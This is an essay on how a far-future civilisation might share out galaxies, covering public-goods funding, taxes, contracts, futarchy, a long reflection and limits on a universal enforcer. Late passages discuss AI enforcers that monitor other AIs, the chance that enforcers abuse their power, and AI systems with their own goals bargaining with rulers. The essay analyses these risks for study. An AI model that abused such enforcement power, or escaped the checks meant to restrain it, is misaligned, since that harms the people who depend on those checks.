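The economist Milton Friedman made this argument about charity in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). If the sight of poverty distresses me, I benefit when anyone relieves it, so I might be willing to give only if everyone else did. Neighbours in a small community can press one another to contribute, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal one. Friedman generally opposed government spending, yet he accepted this problem as a reason for the state to set a minimum standard of living.

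*Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (Hochman and Rodgers, 1969) turned the argument into a claim about efficiency. In its example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. If Mutt cares enough, moving some money from him to Jeff makes both better off, so the transfer can be justified without weighing one man's happiness against the other's. With only two people, Mutt would probably give the money voluntarily. With many Mutts, each may wait for the others to give, so they might all choose to make giving compulsory.

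Hochman and Rodgers assumed that everyone has the same tastes, that taxes don't affect how much people work, and that politics accurately reflects what people want. They predicted that families with incomes under $2,000 would gain the most from taxes and public spending. Estimates for the United States in 1960 instead showed these families gaining about $441 on average, while families in the next bracket up gained $1,110. One explanation they offer is that the very poor had almost no political power. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems* (Kuehn 2022), their colleague James Buchanan at first made an even broader case for redistribution but had largely rejected it by the mid-1970s.

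The argument holds even if people are only slightly altruistic. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, considers people who care a hundred-thousandth as much about a stranger's well-being as about their own. For example, if a million such people each pay a dollar in tax, and a dollar does twice as much good for the poor as for a taxpayer, each taxpayer values the gain to the poor at $20 and the loss to the other taxpayers at $10. After paying her own dollar, she is $9 better off. If she gave a dollar by herself, the gain to the poor would be worth a five-hundredth of a cent to her.

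The term "moral public good" comes from Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020), which was partly a reply to David Friedman's argument that if most people want to feed a hungry man, someone kind will do it without the government. Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving away a dollar is worth only a cent to him. But a tax of a dollar on every noble sends $1,000 to the peasants, which is worth $10 to him.

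A comment under *Moral public goods* calculates the highest tax rate the nobles would accept as

$$1 - \frac{\text{peasants per noble}}{\text{noble's income} \div \text{peasant's income}} = 1 - \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} = 90\%.$$

At this rate, the nobles would be no better off than with no tax. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, they would most prefer half that rate. But if there were 10,000 peasants for each noble, the formula would give zero, and the nobles would reject any tax. A little altruism can therefore justify a large tax or none, depending on the numbers.

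### Ten billion owners and $100 trillion

Forethought applies the idea to a future society of 10 billion people with total wealth of $100 trillion. They can spend it on three things, each costing $1 a unit. *Basics*, such as food and shelter, become less valuable the more of them a person has. *Private projects*, such as copies of oneself, never lose their appeal, but nobody cares about anyone else's. The *shared good* might be new civilisations full of joy and adventure, which everybody values a little. Each person's satisfaction is

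$$u = \sqrt{x} + 0.025\,y + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g,$$

where $x$ is what she spends on her own basics, $y$ is what she spends on her private projects, and $g$ is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

Another dollar spent on basics adds $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ to her satisfaction, which shrinks as $x$ grows. A dollar spent on private projects always adds 0.025, while a dollar spent on the shared good always adds 5 × 10⁻¹², one five-billionth as much.

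A single ruler with all the money would buy basics until another dollar's worth added no more than a private project would:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = 0.025, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 400.$$

She would spend $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. She would never buy the shared good, because private projects always give her five billion times as much for her money.

If everyone has an equal share but decides alone, each person has $10,000 and makes the same comparison. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. Together, 10 billion people spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on private projects.

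Now suppose that they can make a decision that binds them all. When a person votes for everyone to pay another dollar, the shared good receives $10 billion, which adds

$$10^{10} \times 5 \times 10^{-12} = 0.05$$

to her satisfaction. This is twice what a private project would add, so she gives up private projects entirely. It is also more than another dollar of basics would add once she has spent $100 on them, since $1/(2\sqrt{100}) = 0.05$. Each person therefore keeps $100 for basics and pays $9,900 towards the shared good.

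| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| Equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal owners, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 20 + 240 = 260 to 10 + 495 = 505, though nobody becomes less selfish. Forethought concludes that what people's shared goals are may matter more than how much people care about them. Someone who barely cares about the shared good could vote for almost the same tax as someone who cares about nothing else.

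The ruler in the earlier example soon tired of spending on herself and gave away 99.99% of her wealth. The ruler in this model behaves very differently because she has private projects she will never tire of, and nobody to share the cost of anything else.

### Why cheap contracts may not be enough

If everyone else paid for the shared good, a person who kept her money would get 495 from their spending and 260 from her own money, for a total of 755. She would be *free-riding*, or benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it.

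The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must hold back, as when they limit pollution. A plan to keep all living planets wild would be of the second kind, since each owner would have to leave her own planets alone. Sometimes a provider can exclude people who don't pay. For example, a harbour could fund a lighthouse by charging ships a fee. But nobody can stop an owner who doesn't pay from being glad that a distant galaxy is full of happy people.

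Forethought at first hoped that owners could solve the problem by contract, since superintelligent AI might make agreements easy to negotiate and impossible to break. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and each person would rather leave the signing to others. An *assurance contract* is meant to fix this by taking effect only if enough people sign.

Suppose ten owners each value a dollar of shared spending at 20 cents. If a contract requires all ten to sign and pay $1 each, every owner gets $2 of value for $1. Nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But someone might refuse through confusion, or because whoever drafted the contract misjudged what she wanted. If each owner independently has a 99% chance of signing, all ten sign about 90% of the time. A thousand owners would all sign only about 0.004% of the time.

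The contract could require only nine signatures. The shared good would then receive $9, worth $1.80 to each owner. As in Forethought's model, any payment beyond the ninth is wasted. An owner's signature gains her 80 cents if exactly eight of the others sign, because the deal would have failed without her. If all nine others sign, she loses a dollar for nothing. She is indifferent between signing and refusing when

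$$0.8 \times P(\text{exactly 8 others sign}) = 1 \times P(\text{all 9 others sign}).$$

If everyone signs with the same probability $p$, this becomes $0.8 \times 9p^8(1-p) = p^9$, which gives $p \approx 0.88$. At least nine people then sign about 65% of the time. If the others were any more likely to sign, she would rather not sign.

In a large group, one signature is much less likely to decide whether the contract takes effect. Forethought considers a contract that needs 900 signatures from 1,000 people, each of whom values a dollar of shared spending at one cent. It would give each signatory $9 of value for $1, but it takes effect only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value the shared dollar at a thousandth of a cent, the contract would give each signatory $900 of value for $1. Forethought puts its chance of success at 0.001%. Solving Forethought's equation seems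 to give about 0.1%, but the contract would still almost certainly fail. The chance rises to 99% only if people value the shared dollar a hundred times as much.

Organisers could use a lottery to pick exactly 900 of the 1,000 people and require all of them to sign. Every signature would then matter, but one mistaken refusal would again sink the deal. If the organisers responded with a new lottery, people would have a reason to refuse on purpose. Someone who expected everyone to sign next time could refuse now and have a 10% chance of not being picked in the new one.

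Other schemes have similar problems. A *dominant assurance contract* pays signatories a small reward if the deal fails, but people free-ride because they hope the deal will succeed without them. *Quadratic funding* adds matching money to people's donations, and somebody has to supply that money. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that no one-shot scheme of certain kinds can guarantee that everybody will contribute voluntarily.

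Schemes with many rounds, in which people can respond to what others have already paid, have been studied less closely. *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a norm of this general kind, under which people could adjust their contributions step by step until the amounts settled. Newcomers who ignored the norm could not make the original community worse off. But the proposal relies on assumptions about people's preferences, and without them people might be able to manipulate the norm. Milton Friedman noted that social pressure could support such a norm in a small community, though Forethought thinks this pressure may stop working beyond hundreds or thousands of people.

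Even perfectly predictable owners might fail to agree if they could edit their own values. An owner who expected to be offered a funding agreement could make herself stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would see that she would never sign, so they would leave her out and ask the others to contribute. By her original values, she would benefit without contributing. But every owner has the same reason to do this, and if they all did, nobody would be left to fund the good.

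The organisers could announce that the deal must include everyone who had *ever* cared about the good. Changing one's values would then prevent the deal instead of making it cheaper. But the organisers would have to commit to this before anyone else acted, and owners would have a reason to change their values first. Forethought suspects that the problem may have no solution.

### A tax that people vote for

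Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under one government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. It opposes both a libertarian future where owners fully control their resources and a world of millions of independent states.

In its model, a dollar spent on private projects is worth five billion times as much to each person as a dollar spent on the shared good, so at least five billion people have to pay together. Dividing the world into ten independent states with a billion citizens each would leave every state too small to fund the good alone. A national tax of a dollar per person would add only 0.005 to each citizen's satisfaction, compared with 0.025 from spending the dollar privately, so citizens in every state would vote it down. A treaty might bring the states together, and ten governments are easier to gather than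 10 billion people, but each would still prefer that the others paid.

Christiano makes a similar point about foreign aid. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, but they would all prefer a joint commitment to send 50%.

Forethought is unsure how many owners would be needed. It finds it plausible that people value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio is in the billions. In this model, spreading power beyond the required number would add little to spending on the shared good, which would be about $98 trillion with just over five billion people and $99 trillion with 10 billion.

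The result is a strong argument for taxation but a weaker one for private ownership, because the tax in the example takes 99% of everyone's wealth. An authority that spends 99% of all resources is close to running a global plan, even if people vote for it and still hold titles to their galaxies. The authority would need to know how to produce the shared good, keep its own aims from drifting, and check what owners do in galaxies millions of light years away.

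Governments also don't always spend taxes on the goal that justified them. Milton Friedman estimated that American governments spent about $33 billion on welfare programmes in 1961, including farm price supports and public housing. Raising the poorest 20% of households to the lowest income among the other 80% would have cost less than half as much. He also warned that a system in which most people willingly tax themselves to help a few could turn into one in which a majority taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He saw no solution except voters' restraint and goodwill.

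Much also depends on the assumption that people care nothing about one another's private projects. If each person valued a dollar of anyone else's private spending at 3 × 10⁻¹², a one-dollar tax on everybody would add 0.05 to her satisfaction through the shared good, but she would lose 0.025 from her own projects and 0.03 from other people's. Everyone would vote against the tax. The shared good would not be underfunded, because they would all prefer to let one another pursue their own projects.

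### When spreading power does not help

The model also assumes that owners value both private projects and the shared good linearly. Forethought thinks this is plausible for very rich people, but it checks other possibilities.

If both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, spreading power without coordination can make things worse. Let each person's satisfaction be √*x* + √*g*, where *x* is now all her private spending and *g* is total spending on the shared good. A ruler who owned everything would spend half of it on the shared good. If 100 people had equal shares and decided separately, each would keep as much for herself as the whole group spent on the shared good, which would get only about 1% of the total. It takes far more to satisfy 100 people's private wants than one person's. But if the 100 could agree on a tax, each dollar a person gave up would raise $100 for the shared good,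 and about 99% of the total would go to it.

A single ruler sometimes spends more on a shared good than even owners who coordinate. Suppose people each want one unit of private resources and no more, and value the shared good too little to give up any of that unit even if everyone else did the same. If there are 1,000 units in total, a ruler keeps one and spends 999 on the shared good, while a hundred owners keep 100 and spend 900. The difference would be small if resources were abundant. For example, 10 billion people who each wanted only one star system would need a tiny fraction of the stars within reach.

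People might also give a fixed share of their resources to shared goals, regardless of how much good it does. If everybody gave 5%, shared goals would receive 5% whether a ruler decided, owners acted separately or owners coordinated. Forethought says this matches how people usually behave today. They rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity after learning that charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought.

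This seems to me the most serious doubt about the argument, because it is the only one of these patterns that Forethought draws from how people behave today. People who give this way may care about having done their part rather than the total amount of good. A tax might not satisfy that wish, and a cheaper shared good would give them no reason to pay more. But people do vote for taxes much larger than their private donations, so their giving may not show how they would vote on the use of galaxies.

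### What would they agree to fund?

People may coordinate on something less widely shared than the good that everyone values. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to his private projects, 0.01 if it benefits his nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to the good that all 10 billion people value. A billion people share his nationalism. If each of them gives one unit to the nation, he gains

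$$10^9 \times 0.01 = 10 \text{ million},$$

whereas one unit from each of the 10 billion people for the universal good would give him

$$10^{10} \times 0.0001 = 1 \text{ million}.$$

A voter would rather pay a national tax than one for the good that everybody in the world shares. In a world of ten nations of such voters, each nation could coordinate its own citizens perfectly and still spend nothing on that good. A world government could not easily change this by holding a vote, since every voter would prefer national spending.

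A good that everyone values might still be worthless or harmful, and better coordination would then direct more resources to it. Forethought gives the example of people who agree to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves. It would see no value in the reserves and would prefer that people spent the resources on themselves. Conservationists would strongly disagree, and would probably see no value in a tax to fill every galaxy with happy people. People might also agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, which would be worse than spending nothing.

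Much of today's moral agreement is about means rather than ends, so it offers limited reassurance. If there are moral facts, many people might place at least some value on the best use of resources, and a tax could then fund enormous spending on it even if each person cared only a little. But human voters might favour minds like their own, even if other kinds of mind could be much happier on the same energy. A group with a shared goal is also easier to threaten, because an extortionist needs to find only one thing they all hate. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off overall, but it could be bad by the standards of people who mainly want to prevent suffering.

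### Cooperation with people we can never meet

Forethought also has a proposal that would not require a tax. Under *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), a person treats her own choice as evidence about what similar minds are choosing elsewhere. The universe may be large enough to contain huge numbers of minds that make decisions much as Earl does, in places no signal from him will ever reach. If he spends his galaxy on happy people instead of copies of himself, this is some evidence that they are doing the same. He values the happy people they create but not their copies of themselves, so choosing happy people is evidence of an outcome he values much more.

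How much better depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\text{similar deciders who share his shared goals}}{\text{similar deciders who share his private goals}}.$$

For example, if Earl has the values in Forethought's spending model, the evidence must multiply his spending by more than five billion to outweigh his private projects. If there are a trillion similar minds, each with a 1% greater chance of choosing happy people if he does, then his choice would go along with an average of 10 billion others. That is enough as long as nobody else wants the same copies as he does. But if one in a million of these minds shared his private goals, the evidence would multiply his spending on happy people only a million times more than his spending on copies, and he would go back to making copies. Forethought's researchers disagree about how often minds that decide alike would also want the same private things.

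This kind of cooperation would remove the reason to free-ride, because Earl could not expect similar minds to contribute if he didn't. It would also give a single ruler of everything a reason to fund shared goods, so it would matter less how widely power was spread on Earth. The goods might also appeal to a wider range of minds, since those cooperating could include aliens. But if the civilisations that cooperate this way mostly value survival, growth and knowledge, they might fund something close to what locusts want.

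Researchers in *decision theory*, the study of how to choose rationally, have long disagreed about whether Earl should care about such evidence. Suppose he and an exact copy of him sit in separate rooms, and each can either keep $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Under *evidential decision theory*, Earl should send the $3, because his copy will almost certainly do whatever he does, and they will then get $3 each instead of $1. Under *causal decision theory*, he should keep the $1, because he can't change what his copy does and will be $1 richer for keeping it either way. In the case of the galaxies, Earl could never find out what minds beyond the reach of any signal had done. A causal decision theorist who owned a galaxy would say that those minds will act the same way whatever the owner does, so spending on happy people to match them would be a waste.

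## Which arrangements combine common rules with private ownership?

Private owners might accept a common tax to fund shared goods. They may also need common rules about what each owner does with their own property. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defends markets and democracy for the far future, argues that harm to outsiders nearly always stays local. Careless driving, for example, endangers people on the same road but not everybody on Earth. Goldstein and Salib think the side effects most likely to reach everyone are good ones, such as scientific discoveries. That may be true of most things an owner could do with a galaxy, but there are at least two serious exceptions.

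### What owners could do at home

An owner could fill her computers with minds that suffer. Property rights would not protect the victims, and strong defences might keep rescuers out.

An owner could also run an experiment that destroyed everyone else. The example physicists discuss most is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently extreme event might tip a tiny region into a lower state, and that region would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Nobody would see it coming, because light from its edge would arrive barely ahead of it. If it started here today, it could reach about the same 20 billion galaxies as a signal from Earth. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a civilisation with mature technology could trigger vacuum decay on purpose.

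Making people pay for the harm they cause, as the law often does with dangerous activities, would not deter an owner from an experiment that could destroy every galaxy. Suppose the experiment would make her one galaxy 1% more valuable to her, with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all 20 billion. The expected loss to everyone is 20,000 galaxies. Her own expected loss is a millionth of a galaxy, and she expects to gain about a hundredth of one, so she goes ahead. If the experiment goes wrong, she loses her galaxy anyway, and no court or claimant is left to make her pay damages.

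A fee charged in advance would have to be about 20,000 galaxies to cover the expected loss. The owner has only one, so the fee would amount to a ban. Bargaining is no better, even if deals become cheaper, as Goldstein and Salib expect. They follow Coase in treating most harm to outsiders as a failure to make a deal, but paying owners not to risk destroying the universe would give every owner a reason to start building the equipment.

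A ban therefore has to stop the experiment before it begins, which requires monitoring. How close the monitoring must be depends on physics that nobody knows yet. Inspectors could watch for large construction projects if the equipment had to be the size of a planet, but they would have to watch every laboratory if it fitted on a bench. Forethought thinks it plausible that enforcers would need to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system, and hopes they would not need to watch every person. The expected number of failures, over all civilisations and all of time, would also have to be far below one.

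A ban on cruelty could still work if enforcement sometimes failed, but it might require more intrusive inspections. From outside, a computer full of happy minds looks much like one full of miserable ones, so inspectors would have to examine the minds themselves, perhaps at random. If each computer had a 1% chance of being inspected each year, inspectors would have a 63% chance of discovering an ongoing case of cruelty within a century, and would almost certainly discover it within a thousand years. Even such slow detection might deter an owner who expected to lose her galaxy if caught, but inspections this infrequent would be nearly useless against an experiment that took one afternoon.

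### An authority with a short list

Forethought's proposal for an enforcer on every probe takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Forethought found the idea in a supplement to the scenario AI 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

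The enforcer would have to remain stronger than everything else in its star system. It would watch the growth of industry there and make sure any new superintelligent AI was either on its side or unable to interfere with it. It would stop ships from leaving unless they carried a copy of the enforcer, with a possible exception for slow ships that couldn't copy themselves. The first probe capable of winning a race or starting a disaster would need an enforcer on board, because one sent later might never catch up.

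Owners could also ask the enforcers to guarantee their contracts. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to create as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for more than two million years before finding out. An enforcer in Andromeda could check Andy's computers from the first day.

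This design addresses races, conquest, doomsday experiments, the worst cruelty and broken contracts, but it does little to ensure that the galaxies are used well. If Earl's copies felt nothing, he would break no rule by filling his galaxy with them. Forethought contrasts the design with more ambitious schemes, such as turning all matter to one use or letting a very wise AI make every important decision, and suggests it may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

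A short list of prohibitions can still give its enforcer a lot of power, because the enforcer has to interpret it. A ban on torture, for example, needs a definition of suffering that covers kinds of mind nobody has built yet. If the enforcer reads the ban narrowly, an owner can design a mind whose agony doesn't count. A broad reading could treat grief or difficult work as torture, which would let the enforcer regulate most of life without any change to the list.

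Owners could avoid a universal authority by doing without universal rules. In a summary of a Foresight Institute seminar on property in space, James Bennett observes that nations tend to enforce only their own laws, and recommends a more fragmented approach. That might work for mining claims, since neighbouring legal systems can have different rules without much harm, but not for vacuum decay, because a single region that didn't ban triggering it could destroy all the others.

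### Familiar aims nearby, unusual aims far away

Even if enforcers kept the peace, owners with very different aims would still have to decide who got which region. In *Stratified Utopia*, the resources near Earth go to familiar human aims and the distant galaxies go to unusual ones. The same person can have both kinds of aim, wanting to go to parties and raise children but also to maximise total wellbeing. The familiar aims mostly concern particular places and the near future, and a limited amount of resources can satisfy them. More resources always help with the unusual aims, even if they take billions of years to reach.

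Space could be divided into concentric shells around the Earth. The innermost would hold a world much like ours, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people would live for centuries in one shell, have mechanical bodies in the next, and live in virtual worlds in the one after that. In the outermost shells, matter might take whatever form our most developed moral views recommend, and there might be nobody we would recognise as a person.

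A worked example in *Stratified Utopia* shows why both sides might agree. The familiar side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the other side values them the other way round. If each side has half of everything, each scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If they trade so that each has all the resources it values more, each scores 100. The essay argues that markets, negotiation, war or even a ruler with both kinds of aim could lead to the same pattern, so the essay is partly a forecast. It gives the pattern only about a 5% chance, found by multiplying rough probabilities of 75%, 50%, 45% and 30% for four premises, the least likely being that the arrangement would last.

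The design protects people who like their world from neighbours who would convert it into something else. But almost all the resources are in the outer shells, where many groups with linear values might want the same galaxies. As a commenter pointed out, those shells would have to be divided among the groups too, and the design has no rule for doing so. Another commenter objected that some people's utopias are terrible by other people's standards. The author replied that people who object to others' utopias usually care about scale, and so would mind more about distant regions than about Earth. That seems to make the problem worse, because if the conservationist hates the thought of anyone settling a wild planet a billion light years away, a nearby park won't satisfy her.

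The inner shells would also need protection from knowledge of the outer ones, so *Stratified Utopia* proposes information "firewalls" between them. Somebody in the innermost shell might then die of old age without learning that people elsewhere lived for centuries. The paper acknowledges that this is unfair, and suggests moving people to an outer shell when they die if they would agree to it after reflection. An authority that hid the truth from people and decided what they would want on reflection would have far more power than a nightwatchman.

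### Titles that cost something to keep

If every title were permanent, a mistake in the first division could last as long as the galaxies. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a tax that would make it easier for property to change hands. They had in mind land and other assets on Earth, where an owner can hold out for much more than an asset is worth to her, so that it never reaches someone who would use it better. Under their *self-assessed tax*, each owner names a price for what she owns and pays a percentage of that price in tax. She must sell to anyone who offers that price.

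Suppose a lifeless galaxy is worth 100 to its owner, and one possible buyer appears this year. She knows only that it is worth something between 0 and 200 to him, with every value equally likely. If she names a price $p$, he buys with probability $1 - p/200$. If he doesn't, she keeps a galaxy worth 100 to her. With a tax rate of $t$, her expected result is

$$p\left(1 - \frac{p}{200}\right) + 100 \times \frac{p}{200} - tp,$$

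which is largest when $p = 150 - 100t$.

| Tax rate | Price she names | Chance that he buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 25% |
| 20% | 130 | 35% |
| 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 80% | 70 | 65% |

With no tax, she names a price of 150, so a buyer who values the galaxy at 140 doesn't buy it, even though it is worth more to him than to her. With a 50% tax, she names what it is worth to her, and he buys it exactly when it is worth more to him. With an 80% tax, she names only 70 and might lose it to someone who values it at 75, which is less than it is worth to her. The best rate for getting the galaxy to the person who values it most equals the chance that someone who values it more than she does will turn up during the year, which is one half in this example. If such a buyer came along only once in a thousand years, the best annual rate would be about 0.1%.

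The tax also discourages improvements. Suppose she could spend 8 to make the galaxy worth 10 more to everyone. At the 50% rate, she would pay 5 more in tax, leaving a gain of only 5, less than the 8 she spent. A lower rate would encourage her to invest but leave more galaxies with the wrong owners.

If everyone received an equal share of the tax revenue, people who got little in the first division, or who were born after it, would have some income from the galaxies. The rich could still outbid them, and the tax does nothing to stop cruelty. It is hardest on people like the conservationist. A nature reserve earns nothing, but she would have to name a very high price to protect it and pay tax on that price every year. If Earl paid her price, he could settle the living planets, and buying the galaxy back later would not restore them. An extortionist could also use a public list of prices to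 find out what each owner cared about most. The tax seems much better suited to lifeless galaxies and stores of fuel than to reserves or places where people live.

A simpler option is to let titles expire. Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024) quotes Rebecca Lowe's proposal for temporary titles to land in space, inspired by Henry George's idea that landowners should pay the community for land they did not create. People would compete for plots by paying rent, which would rise and fall with demand. They would keep all their profits from permitted uses and get some of the rent back if they met certain conditions, such as helping to reduce poverty.

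Time limits can also make agreement easier to reach. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes how countries founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

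A nineteen-year lease would be useless for a distant galaxy, since even a thousand-year lease on a galaxy a million light years away would end long before the tenant arrived. Tenants whose leases were about to end would also have a reason to burn whatever fuel was left. A rule could ration it, so that someone with a ten-million-year lease on a star that shines for ten billion years could use only 0.1% of the star's energy. But inspectors would have to check that tenants obeyed the rule, and the people living there when the lease ended might have nowhere to go. *Stratified Utopia* favors dividing the universe by distance rather than by time, partly because nobody would then have to evict residents at the end of a lease.

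Another possibility is to grant permanent titles gradually. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario's supplement raises the idea of releasing a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and so on. If every later date were ten times the one before, eight of the ten shares would be released within 100 million years, and by then only about 2% of the galaxies would be out of reach. People could correct mistakes between rounds. One commenter objected that they would also copy themselves between rounds to claim more shares. The reply was that all copies of a person could count as one claimant. That would prevent this, but after a million years of separate lives, two copies might have little in common except their origin, and each could reasonably ask for her own share.

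### Voting on aims and betting on means

Owners would still have to make some decisions together, such as how to spend tax revenue or when to release more galaxies. Hanson designed *futarchy* for collective decisions like these, though he had ordinary governments in mind. He hoped it would make better use of what people know. Voters rarely know much about a policy's consequences and lose little by being wrong, whereas speculators lose money when they are wrong.

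Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of how well society is doing. Speculators then bet on what the measure will be if a proposal passes and, separately, if the proposal fails. After the decision, the organisers cancel the bets on the option not chosen and return the money. Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 1, and each contract pays the measure's value in 50 years. If contracts that depend on releasing more galaxies trade at 0.63 and those that depend on waiting trade at 0.58, the proposal to release more galaxies passes.

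This divides the work sensibly. The community decides what it wants, and anyone who knows something useful can profit by revealing it. But the market will select policies that raise a bad measure as efficiently as a good one. If voters leave software minds out of the measure, speculators will approve policies that make those minds miserable if the policies raise the measure. Prices can also mislead. Suppose the community would release galaxies only if it were already peaceful and prosperous. The measure would then be higher after a release even if the release had done no good.

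Bets also have to pay out while somebody still cares about the money, and nobody would bet much today on the state of a galaxy in a million years. Speculators could instead bet on what a panel will think in 50 years, but then the decision can be no better than the panel's judgment.

Futarchy fails most badly with experiments that could destroy everything. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which counts as 0, and a 90% chance of raising the measure to 0.7. The average is 0.63. Without the experiment the measure would be 0.65, so the proposal should fail. But a speculator who buys the contract for 0.68 makes a profit of 0.02 if people survive, and if everyone dies, his loss won't matter to him. Competition between speculators would push the price to about 0.7, and the experiment would go ahead. A civilisation that used futarchy would need some other way to decide which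 experiments to ban.

### Thinking before dividing

If we don't yet know how the galaxies should be used, we could wait before dividing them. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good future would be before it does anything irreversible. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this.

*Carving up the future* warns that whoever is in power when AI takes off may divide the universe hastily, with poor evidence and outdated moral ideas, long before anyone launches a probe. It compares this to a similarly hasty agreement between Spain and Portugal to split the newly discovered lands. Spain took the west and Portugal the east, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese today.

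Goldstein and Salib object that a long reflection may be much less liberal than it sounds. At 3% annual growth, an economy becomes more than 350 times as large in 200 years. They argue that people could spend those 200 years preparing for such a change only if they first prevented it, and ask whether this would mean banning AI development and space settlement.

Their objection is stronger against a pause in all growth than against a pause in claiming other stars. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. An economy that started by using all the sunlight on Earth could grow at 3% a year for about 700 years before it needed another star, which leaves plenty of time to think. But if AI made the economy double every year, that time would shrink to about 30 years.

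People would also need rules for the solar system in the meantime. Forethought warns that a single country or company could take most of the solar system's resources and outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Reflection would then continue, but only that party's conclusions would matter. To keep options open, Forethought suggests that new space treaties make any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Countries could also agree now to limits that would take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such limits might be easier to accept today, while few governments expect to reach that threshold soon.

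An AI might fit millions of years of human reflection into an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if it reached conclusions that most people rejected. Forcing everyone to obey them would impose a plan, but if the AI could only argue for them in public, it might persuade hardly anyone. Persuading so few seems less disappointing than they suggest, at least if people own separate shares, because even a few owners who changed their minds could use billions of galaxies better.

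A long reflection is the only one of these designs that directly addresses the risk of poor aims. But somebody has to prevent launches while it lasts and give up that power when it ends. Its guardians would find it harder to prolong if it continued only when people voted to renew it every 20 years, though the guardians might also count the votes and could then rig the result.

### Who restrains the enforcer?

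Each of these designs needs an authority that can ground a ship, shut down a laboratory or evict a tenant. If it could do this everywhere, against any resistance, it could also tell owners what to do with their galaxies. The difference between common rules and a global plan would then depend on the authority's restraint.

The best case for constitutional safeguards is that they have already restrained very powerful governments. Goldstein and Salib imagine a federation in which the widest level of government sets only a few basic rules and more local levels can require more of their members. Elections remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and voters only need to know that things are going badly, not which policy is best. Courts and legislatures check the executive, and a bill of rights puts some decisions beyond the reach of any ordinary majority. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument about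 lock-in requires an institution with uncontested dominance. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that liberal constitutions are designed to prevent one.

Seizing power to achieve a better future can also be worse than accepting a liberal society. Suppose a well-meaning group has a 20% chance of taking over, and would achieve 50% of the possible value if it succeeded and none if it failed. Its plan is worth 10% on average, so a liberal society that was certain to achieve 45% would be far better. The numbers are invented, but they show that a coup is not justified just because few possible futures are very good.

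Machines might also keep to their limits better than officials do. As Forethought hopes, engineers may eventually be able to prove that an enforcer can act only on the items on its list. They could also divide power among several enforcers. Suppose three separately built enforcers each have a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of trying to abuse their power.

| Who must agree before they use force | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of abuse |
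|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Different powers could have different rules. Any one enforcer might be able to pause a suspicious experiment, while all three would have to agree before they could seize a galaxy or extend the list. An unnecessary pause does little harm, but a wrongful conquest could last for ever. These figures assume that the enforcers fail independently, however. If one company built all three, or one of them could corrupt the others, the real risks could be much higher.

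One argument against relying on safeguards is that rulers could lose their reason to accept limits. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that Goldstein and Salib discuss, the rich give the poor the vote because they fear a revolution and need to make a promise they can't easily take back. Rulers served by loyal machines would have no revolution to fear. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might bargain with rulers as the poor once did.

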